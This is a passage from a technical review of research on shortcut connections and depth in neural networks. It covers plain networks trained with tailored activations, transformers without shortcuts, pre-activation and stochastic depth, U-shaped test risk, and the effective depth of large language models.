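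4. Replace the activation function φ(z) with c · (φ(az + b) + d), and solve numerically for the constants a, b, c and d that meet four conditions. A signal with variance 1 must keep that variance, small errors in the variance must neither grow nor shrink, unrelated inputs must stay unrelated, and the slope must have the value from step 3.
5. Use the new function in every layer and keep its four constants fixed during training.

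The slope in step 3 is the χ that separates order from chaos. A value of 1.004 puts each layer slightly on the chaotic side. Over the whole network, the squared difference between two nearly identical images grows by a factor of only 1.5, whatever the depth. With ζ = 1 the network would be exactly linear at the start of training, and Martens and colleagues argue that it would be slow to learn anything nonlinear. The constants don't limit what the network can represent, because its weights and biases can absorb them.

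They tested the method on a 101-layer residual network for ImageNet after removing its shortcuts and batch normalisation. They trained it with two optimisers: gradient descent with random batches and momentum (SGD), and K-FAC, which estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps in directions where the curvature is low. They used no weight decay and tuned the learning rate automatically for fast training.

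With K-FAC, the reshaped plain networks with tanh or softplus (a smooth version of the ReLU) units reached high training accuracy as fast as the standard residual network, but they generalised less well, with lower test accuracy. Even with K-FAC, plain ReLU networks without the reshaping trained much more slowly. With SGD, the reshaped networks also fitted their training images less well than the residual network, and the gap in test accuracy was larger than with K-FAC.

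Martens and colleagues also put shortcuts back into the reshaped networks, still without batch normalisation. With K-FAC, the shortcuts made little difference to training speed or test accuracy, except in ReLU networks, where they helped with fitting. That would suggest that the reshaped networks' lower test accuracy had little to do with their lack of shortcuts. With SGD, the shortcuts helped considerably, probably by improving the fit.

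### Tailored Activation Transformation

Deep Kernel Shaping works poorly with ReLU units, which have too few adjustable constants to meet all four conditions. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, solved this by using the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope s where the ReLU would replace them with zero. (This is Guodong Zhang, not the Zhang who proposed Fixup.) In a wide network with these units, one layer changes the correlation between two inputs from ρ to

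ρ′ = ρ + (1 − s)² / (π(1 + s²)) × (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ)

With s = 0 this is the formula for an ordinary ReLU layer, and with s = 1 the layer is linear and leaves ρ unchanged. Tailored Activation Transformation chooses s to suit the depth:

1. Choose the correlation η that two unrelated inputs should have at the end of the network. Zhang and colleagues used 0.9 or 0.95.
2. Take a trial value of s, start from ρ = 0 and apply the formula once for each layer.
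3. If the final correlation is above η, raise s. If it is below η, lower s. Repeat until they match.
4. Multiply the leaky ReLU by √(2/(1 + s²)) so that the signal keeps its size, use it in every layer, and leave s fixed during training.

For 100 layers and η = 0.9, the search gives a slope of about 0.57. Two inputs that start out uncorrelated then end with a correlation of 0.90, and two that start with a correlation of 0.9 end at about 0.96. In an ordinary ReLU network, the same pairs end at 0.996 and 0.997.

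The plain network of Zhang and colleagues also contains the identity, this time in its activation function, because the leaky ReLU is a mixture of the identity and the ReLU, sz + (1 − s) max(0, z). They proved that this network changes correlations in exactly the same way as a particular residual network without normalisation, whose shortcut supplies a fraction 2s/(1 + s²) of each block's variance, which is 86% for s = 0.57.

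They tested the method on ImageNet with plain networks made by removing shortcuts and batch normalisation from standard residual networks. The table gives top-1 accuracy on the validation images:

| Layers | Optimiser | Passes through the data | Residual | Plain | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | K-FAC | 90 | 76.4% | 74.6% | 1.8 |
| 50 | K-FAC | 180 | 76.6% | 76.0% | 0.6 |
| 50 | SGD | 90 | 76.3% | 71.0% | 5.3 |
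| 50 | SGD | 180 | 76.6% | 72.3% | 4.3 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 90 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 3.6 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 180 | 77.6% | 75.9% | 1.7 |
| 101 | SGD | 90 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 7.9 |
| 101 | SGD | 180 | 77.6% | 73.8% | 3.8 |

Much of the difference after 90 passes seems to come from unfinished training. With K-FAC, doubling the number of passes raised the accuracy of the plain networks by 1.4 and 1.7 points, while the residual networks barely changed. At 50 layers, SGD matched K-FAC, but only after just over twice as many passes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that plain networks have loss surfaces with worse curvature, which slows down simple optimisers. They did not publish the residual networks' training accuracy alongside that of the plain networks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gaps of 0.6 and 1.7 points comes from fitting the training data and how much from generalising.

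The plain networks no longer get much worse with depth, but they don't get better either. With K-FAC and 180 passes, they reached 76.0% accuracy at 50 layers and 75.9% at 101, while the residual network gained a full point. The gap between plain and residual networks is therefore larger at 101 layers.

### Generalisation at equal training accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also trained plain ReLU networks initialised on the critical line. With K-FAC and 90 passes through the training data, these reached 72.6% accuracy at 50 layers and 71.8% at 101, about two points below the networks with tailored activations. The ReLU networks had about the same training accuracy as the tailored ones, so the tailored networks did better because they generalised better.

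This is some of the best evidence that keeping inputs distinguishable helps a network both train and generalise. The two kinds of network were plain, had the same depth, used the same optimiser and could fit their training images. The activation function also changed from ReLU to leaky ReLU, which might have a small effect of its own. But tailored tanh networks also beat tanh networks on the critical line, by 2.5 points at 50 layers and 3.6 at 101.

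Doubling the networks' width slightly reduced the remaining difference. K-FAC would have needed too much memory at that width, so Zhang and colleagues used SGD, which is slower, and trained the plain networks for 360 passes through the training data to compensate. They trained the residual networks for 90 passes, because those overfitted with 360.

| Network in Zhang and colleagues | Plain ReLU, critical line | Plain, tailored | Residual |
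|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, usual width | 72.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| 50 layers, double width | 73.5% | 77.3% | 77.9% |
| 101 layers, usual width | 62.4% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| 101 layers, double width | 66.5% | 77.6% | 78.6% |

Doubling the width slightly narrowed the difference between plain and residual networks, from 0.7 to 0.6 points at 50 layers and from 1.4 to 1.0 at 101. After enough training, even SGD brings a 101-layer plain network within about a point of a residual one.

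### What remains when batch normalisation is out of the comparison

The standard residual networks in these tables have batch normalisation and the plain ones don't, so the difference between them isn't due to shortcuts alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks without normalisation, using the tailored activation and the block

y = 0.8x + 0.6F(x)

The squares of the weights 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, which keeps the signal's variance steady. With K-FAC and 180 passes, these networks reached 77.0% at 50 layers and 78.4% at 101, slightly better than the standard residual networks. The plain networks scored 1.0 and 2.5 points lower than these networks. This comparison isolates the effect of the shortcut better than the first table does, and it shows a larger benefit from it.

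It also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that shortcuts hardly changed the test accuracy of networks with Deep Kernel Shaping. When Zhang and colleagues trained such networks with K-FAC and softplus units, shortcuts raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.3% at 50 layers and from 73.9% to 76.8% at 101. Unlike Martens and colleagues, they used weight decay and dropout where these helped. They also chose ζ based on results. Shortcuts may therefore help more in networks tuned for test accuracy.

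Batch normalisation doesn't make up for missing shortcuts. Plain ReLU networks with batch normalisation, trained with SGD, reached 72.6% accuracy at 50 layers but only 43.4% at 101, so the degradation that He and colleagues reported is still easy to reproduce. Changing only the optimiser, to K-FAC, raised the 101-layer result to 67.6%. That recovers most of the lost accuracy but is still five points below the 50-layer network trained with SGD.

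In the main experiments, each K-FAC step took about 2.5 times as long as an SGD step. Updating the curvature estimate less often reduced this to 1.25 times with little effect on the results.

### Transformers without shortcuts

More recent attempts have moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which depend more heavily on shortcuts. Their self-attention layers replace the signal for each image patch or piece of text with a weighted average of all the signals, and repeated averaging makes the signals more alike. In the vision transformers of *Representations Have Trajectories*, the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's outputs vary, fell from about 39.7 in the first block to a low of 11.3 in nine-layer networks without shortcuts. It stayed much higher in the networks with shortcuts.

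Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues found in *Always Skip Attention* (2025) that self-attention fails catastrophically in training without a shortcut, while the other parts of a vision transformer still work fairly well. Older designs such as convolutional networks also perform well without shortcuts, so this dependence on them is fairly new.

Language models without shortcuts also fit their training data poorly, as the plain networks of 2015 did. According to *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), the training loss of a standard transformer with its shortcuts removed got stuck at around 7.5, which means giving the correct next piece of text a probability of about 1 in 1,800. Changing the attention layers to preserve differences in their input at the start of training made these networks trainable, but they learned more slowly. Putting shortcuts back in a weighted form was one way to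 match the standard transformer's training loss in the same number of steps. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) also reports lower training error with shortcuts in transformers of 2, 6 and 10 layers.

In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers without shortcuts by changing only the starting weights. From an analysis of a single block, they attribute the benefit of shortcuts to better conditioning, which suitable starting weights can also provide. On dense prediction tasks, such as labelling every part of an image, the resulting networks beat strong baselines that had shortcuts. Here, removing shortcuts improved results on new images, but this doesn't show that it would do so in ordinary classification.

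*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) trains transformers without shortcuts by combining orthogonal starting weights with a second-order or similar optimiser and adjusting the sharpness of the attention averages to the depth. The signals inside these networks contain fewer extreme values than in transformers with shortcuts, so the networks lose less accuracy when their numbers are rounded to a few bits. The paper describes the result as a trade-off between accuracy and compressibility, so transformers with shortcuts were still more accurate before rounding.

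In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026) extended the approach to a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. They removed the shortcuts from the encoder, which identifies what the picture contains, but not from the decoder, which produces it. To keep attention from averaging all the patches together at the start of training, they initialized the two weight matrices that determine how much each patch attends to the others with the same random orthogonal matrix, so that each patch at first attends mostly to itself.

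After 80 passes through ImageNet, the version with 458 million weights improved its FID from 8.98 to 7.68, and the version with 675 million weights from 7.27 to 6.81. FID measures how much the overall statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and lower is better. The encoder's features also did better overall on tasks such as classification, with nearly 40% fewer blocks.

But these encoders aren't plain networks in the 2015 sense, because the decoder receives the sum of every encoder block's output, along with the original patches. No signal can skip a block on its way through the encoder, but the gradient has a direct route from the decoder to every block.

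## Whether residual networks escape the harm of depth

A deep network usually loses some accuracy when its shortcuts are removed, but extra layers don't always help even with shortcuts in place. The 1,202-layer residual network of He and colleagues did worse on new CIFAR-10 images than their 110-layer one. They blamed overfitting, because the network was too large for its training set, and suggested stronger regularisation. Other changes gave much lower errors in three papers from 2016.

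### Clearing the shortcut

In the 2015 design a ReLU follows each addition, so a block computes

y = max(0, x + F(x))

The input x is never negative, because it comes out of an earlier ReLU. The branch can therefore raise a channel without limit but lower it only to zero. According to *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), this cut-off does little harm at 164 layers but takes effect more often at 1,000, where the training error fell very slowly at first. The paper's remedy, pre-activation, moves batch normalisation and the ReLU to the start of the branch, before the weights. Nothing then acts on the sum, and the shortcut runs uninterrupted through all the blocks with the same grid size.

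| CIFAR-10 test error | Original block | Pre-activation block |
|---|---|---|
| 110 layers | 6.61% | 6.37% |
| 164 layers | 5.93% | 5.46% |
| 1,001 layers | 7.61% | 4.92% |

Going from 164 to 1,001 layers raised the error by 1.7 points with the original block and lowered it by half a point with pre-activation. Both 1,001-layer networks have 10.2 million weights, so the number of weights can't be the whole reason the one with the original block did badly.

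Some of the improvement came from easier training, since the 1,001-layer pre-activation network reached the lowest training loss in the study. At 110 and 164 layers, the pre-activation networks generalised better than the original ones, with a lower test error despite a slightly higher final training loss. The researchers attribute this to batch normalisation. In the original block, the branch's normalised output is added to an unnormalised shortcut signal, so the next weights receive an unnormalised input. With pre-activation, every layer of weights receives a normalised input.

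Extra depth also harmed a residual network on ImageNet. With the original block, a 200-layer network had a lower training error than a 152-layer one but a higher test error, 21.8% against 21.3%. With pre-activation, the 200-layer network had the lower test error, 20.7% against 21.1%.

*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* also shows that high training error, the older problem, easily returns. Halving the signal on every shortcut of a 110-layer network made training fail, which is unsurprising because over 54 blocks the signal is multiplied by 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Putting a small trained weight matrix on every shortcut raised the test error from 6.61% to 12.22%, although the same change had slightly helped He and colleagues' 34-layer network. A trained matrix can learn to copy its input, so the network with matrices could represent everything the original could. Its training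 error was still higher, so the problem was optimisation.

### Training with blocks missing

*Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) took up the suggestion of stronger regularisation. Ordinary dropout, which He and colleagues had in mind, gave practically no improvement on a 110-layer residual network with batch normalisation. Stochastic depth switches off whole branches instead. For each batch of images, block l of L stays active with probability

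p_l = 1 − (l/L)(1 − p_L)

where p_L, the probability for the last block, is 0.5. The first blocks are almost always active and the last one half the time, so a network with 54 blocks trains with about 40 of them on average. At test time every block is active, with its branch output multiplied by p_l.

This training method lowered the CIFAR-10 test error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%. A 1,202-layer network trained the same way reached 4.91%, so roughly 1,100 extra layers lowered the error by about a third of a percentage point.

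The same paper includes a repeat of the 1,202-layer experiment without stochastic depth, which had an error of 6.67% instead of 7.93%. Going from 110 to 1,202 layers therefore raised the error by about a quarter of a point, compared with 1.5 points in 2015. The repeat used 300 passes through the data, where He and colleagues used about 164, and the researchers reported the test error from the pass with the lowest error on 5,000 held-out images. Much of the original increase seems to have come from the training recipe.

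On ImageNet, stochastic depth didn't help a 152-layer network, which had an error of 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it after 120 passes.

### Width in place of depth

*Wide Residual Networks* (2016) questions whether a thousand layers are worth having. It keeps the pre-activation block and multiplies the number of channels by a factor k, which multiplies the number of weights by about k².

| Network | Layers | Weights | CIFAR-10 test error |
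|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1,001 | 10.2 million | 4.92% |
| Original block, stochastic depth | 1,202 | 19.4 million | 4.91% |
| Wide, k = 4 | 40 | 8.9 million | 4.53% |
| Wide, k = 8 | 16 | 11.0 million | 4.27% |
| Wide, k = 10 | 28 | 36.5 million | 4.00% |

A 16-layer network with about as many weights as the 1,001-layer one made fewer mistakes. The 40-layer network trained eight times faster than the 1,001-layer one, because graphics processors handle a few large multiplications better than many small ones in sequence. The 28-layer network has more than 700 weights per training image and the lowest error in the table, which is another reason to doubt that the 1,202-layer network overfit because of its size. The researchers concluded that residual networks work well mainly because of their blocks, not extreme depth.

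Depth still mattered within a smaller range. With k = 8 and slightly different image preparation, the error was 4.81% at 16 layers, 4.38% at 22 and 4.66% at 40. The difference between 22 and 40 layers is only 28 test images, so these numbers alone are weak evidence that the error rises again with more depth.

### Test loss that falls and then rises

Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, looked for that turn. They varied the number of blocks in a standard four-stage residual network with batch normalisation to get depths from 10 to 100 layers. The first stage had 16, 32 or 64 channels, and the number doubled at each later stage. They trained every network on a random 25,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for 500 passes, using squared-error loss, and averaged three runs.

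At each of the three widths, the test loss fell and then rose as layers were added. All of these networks reached a training loss near zero, so Nichani and colleagues ruled out difficulty in training as the cause. This is harm from depth in the strict sense, and it happened even with shortcuts.

Test loss still rose with depth when there were only 500 training images per class. Adding blocks to the third stage did more harm than adding them to the first, probably because the third stage has a smaller image grid, so each convolution covers more of the picture. However, residual networks with 8 channels in the first stage did not reach zero training loss even at large depths, and their test loss fell with depth and then levelled off.

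Yang and colleagues, whose training method Nichani and colleagues adapted, had found that the total error usually fell as depth increased from 18 to 50 layers. The two results agree only if the error starts to rise late in that range or beyond it, or if differences between the designs change where that happens.

Nichani and colleagues also trained plain convolutional networks with batch normalisation on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classes. The deeper networks reached 100% training accuracy, but past a certain depth their test accuracy dropped sharply towards that of a wide fully connected network, and sometimes below it. Xiao and colleagues' theory predicts this decline for networks without batch normalisation, and the experiment suggests that batch normalisation doesn't prevent it.

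Nichani and colleagues then tested infinitely wide convolutional networks, to remove the effects of random starting weights, limited width and batch normalisation. These networks are kernel regressions, like the infinitely deep fully connected kernels of Huang and colleagues, but computed at finite depths. They were fitted to 250 photographs of planes and 250 of trucks without a penalty, so the fit was exact at every depth. The test loss again fell up to a critical depth and rose after it. Because these kernels have no shortcuts, they show that depth itself can cause the harm in a convolutional network, but not how much of it a shortcut removes.

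### A linear model of the best depth

A simpler model shows why an intermediate depth might be best. Take away the ReLUs and treat an image as a strip of p pixels. The kernel of an infinitely wide network of depth D is then

K(x, x′) = xᵀ Θ_D x′

where the table Θ_D gives a weight to each pair of pixels, one from each image. Each convolution with a filter of three pixels replaces every entry of the table by a sum along its diagonal:

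new Θ[i, j] = Θ[i − 1, j − 1] + Θ[i, j] + Θ[i + 1, j + 1]

Entries outside the table count as zero. If the network ends by averaging over all positions, every entry of Θ₀ is 1. The kernel then compares only the total brightness of the two images. For a strip of four pixels, the largest entry at each distance, as a share of the largest in the whole table, changes with depth like this:

| Distance between the two pixels | No layers | 2 layers | 10 layers |
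|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same pixel) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.00006 |

At infinite depth only the first row remains, and the kernel compares the images pixel by pixel, ignoring how neighbouring pixels vary together. Recognising an object usually requires combining pixels over a moderate distance, which matches a moderate depth.

Nichani and colleagues then worked out how Θ affects the variance and bias parts of the test error in linear regression with more pixels than training examples. Suppose the true labels are xᵀβ plus random noise. The variance, which comes from fitting the noise, is smallest when Θ is proportional to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. The bias falls as Θ moves towards ββᵀ, the table that responds only to the pattern β that determines the label. As depth increases, Θ_D can move closer to these ideal tables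 and then away from them, in which case the test error falls and then rises.

They checked the bias part on handwritten zeros and ones, fitting 10 digits at a time and testing on a set of 100. The loss was lowest at about the depth where Θ_D was closest in direction to β. But the labels had no noise, so the test gives no evidence about variance.

In the linear model, a residual layer keeps the old table and adds α² times the new one, where α is the branch scale. Suppose each plain layer shrinks a pattern in the table by 10% relative to the dominant pattern. After 50 plain layers, 0.5% of it remains. With shortcuts and α = 1, each layer shrinks it by 5%, and 8% remains after 50 layers. With α = 1/√50, about 91% remains. These figures are for the kernel that describes training only the last layer. In this model, shortcuts alone only delay the harm, but suitably weakening the branches as well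 nearly stops it. Belfer and colleagues' fully connected kernels behaved in much the same way.

### Larger datasets

On ImageNet, He and colleagues' networks improved as depth increased from 50 to 152 layers, and the later EfficientNet family also gained from depth. Nichani and colleagues argue that depth helped because these networks had not reached a training loss near zero. A network that still misclassifies training images can gain from extra layers by fitting those images better. Their own 8-channel networks, which never quite fitted the data, support this.

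The reply is reasonable, but interpolation doesn't reliably predict whether depth does harm. The 200-layer ImageNet network with the original block got worse on new images, although by this account ImageNet residual networks don't interpolate. Conversely, Li and colleagues' residual networks on CIFAR-10 fitted at least 99.7% of their training images at every depth, yet their test error fell between 20 and 110 layers. Those depths could lie on the falling half of the curve. The depth at which the curve turns seems to depend heavily on the design and the training method, since pre-activation and stochastic depth both moved it beyond 1,000 layers on the same 50,000 images.

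### Bounds that stay finite as depth grows

Some theorists have proved upper limits on the generalisation gap that do not grow with depth at all. They treat a residual network as a numerical solution of a differential equation. Each block computes

x_(l+1) = x_l + (T/L) [W_l ψ(V_l x_l + b_l) + c_l]

where ψ is the activation function, W_l, V_l, b_l and c_l are trainable, and T is a fixed number. The standard way to follow a curve numerically, Euler's method, takes L small steps of length T/L in the current direction, and this is the same calculation. Doubling the number of layers halves the steps, so a deeper network follows the path more finely but goes no further along it.

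The theorem in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best network in a class can match randomly assigned labels of +1 and −1. If a class can match random labels well, a good fit to real labels is weak evidence about new data. The proof follows this quantity from layer to layer. If B limits the size of the weights (the sum of absolute values in any row of a weight matrix) and the activation function has a slope of at most 1, each block multiplies the complexity by at most

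1 + 2(T/L)B²

and adds a small amount that also shrinks like 1/L. With T = 6 and B = 1, the factors multiply to 729 for 6 blocks, about 17,000 for 24 blocks, and never more than e¹² ≈ 163,000. With full-strength branches, each block would triple the bound, and 24 blocks would give about 280 billion.

For S training images, the resulting bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√S. Marion's earlier bound shrinks only like S^(−1/4) and also requires neighbouring layers to have similar weights. The new theorem for networks with finitely many layers does not require this, but its counterpart for the continuous equation assumes that the weights change smoothly along the path.

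The values are far too large to predict anything. With 50,000 images, √S is about 224, so the exponential factor alone contributes 163,000/224 ≈ 730, and the theorem multiplies this by several more terms. The gap can't exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. It would take about 26 billion images for √S to exceed the exponential factor. With B = 2 instead of 1, the exponent rises from 12 to 48. A limit this high is compatible with a test loss that stays flat, falls or rises with depth, so it doesn't conflict with the U-shaped curves.

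The T/L scaling is also a strong assumption. The networks of 2015 had a branch scale of 1, and batch normalisation scales the branches down only by a factor of about 1/√L at the start of training. With α = 1/√L, the same calculation gives (1 + 2/√L)^L, which is about 80 million at 100 blocks and keeps growing with depth. The proof therefore does not give a finite limit at the scale that other theory and several experiments support.

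In the paper's experiments, the researchers measured the gap and did not compare it with the value of the bound. They trained networks with four stages of up to 32 blocks each on three image collections. The difference between test and training loss did not grow with depth, and it fell roughly like 1/√S as they added training images. Depth made little difference to accuracy when data were plentiful:

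| Test accuracy, T = 6 | 6 blocks per stage | 24 blocks per stage |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 50,000 images | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 images | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 49.2% | 53.4% |

Unlike the networks of Nichani and colleagues, these networks show no upturn at a comparable depth. Their weaker branches may be the reason, though the two studies also differed in loss, training length and amount of data.

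Measurements on language models partly support the differential-equation picture. Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each middle layer turns the signal in Pythia models of several sizes. The average angle fell roughly as 1/depth, as expected if each layer takes a step of length T/L. But the weak correlation between consecutive changes doesn't fit a smooth curve, whose consecutive steps should point in similar directions.

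### What the last layers of language models add

If each layer's contribution shrinks as layers are added, the last ones may do very little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on ten school mathematics problems. As in De and Smith's networks with batch normalisation, the running sum on the shortcut grows, so it is harder for later layers to change. Each layer's contribution relative to the sum was steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

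Csordás and colleagues next skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what the model computed for later words, but it changed the prediction of the current word about as much as skipping an early layer did. The later layers therefore seem mainly to refine that prediction. The researchers also trained linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as they would if the deeper model spread the same computation over more steps. Still, deeper models generally scored better across 132 openly available ones, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of size.

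Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found that the share of layers that contributed substantially stayed about the same in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The models did not use more of their layers on harder problems. But how much the later layers matter depends on the test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that, when layers were removed, the early ones mattered most for predicting text and looking up facts, while the middle and late ones were essential for reasoning and writing longer answers.

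This pattern is now called the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) attributes it to growing signal variance, which pushes the deeper layers towards copying their input. If so, the weak branches that make deep residual networks trainable would also explain why their last layers add little.

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared deep, narrow language models with shallower, wider ones. Each model had about 400 million weights and was trained on 8 billion tokens at the best learning rate found for its design. With standard residual connections, the loss on new text rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32, or about 2% higher perplexity. A narrower model needs fewer weights for its vocabulary tables, so the 32-layer model had more in its layers, yet it still did worse. With about 20 tokens per weight, overfitting is an unlikely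 cause, so the result looks more like the trade-off in the wide image classifiers than the U-shaped curve of networks that fit their training data exactly.

Two newer kinds of residual connection reversed the trend. Hyper-connections carry several parallel versions of the signal and learn to mix them, and their loss fell from 2.729 at 16 layers to 2.699 at 32. Attention residuals give each layer a weighted combination of all the earlier layers' outputs, and their loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Both kept improving up to 70 layers. But a version of attention residuals that uses fewer computing resources did best at 20 layers, and hyper-connections showed no clear benefit from depth in models of 1.6 billion weights. Wang and colleagues also found that the deeper, narrower models needed more computation and memory and used the hardware less efficiently.
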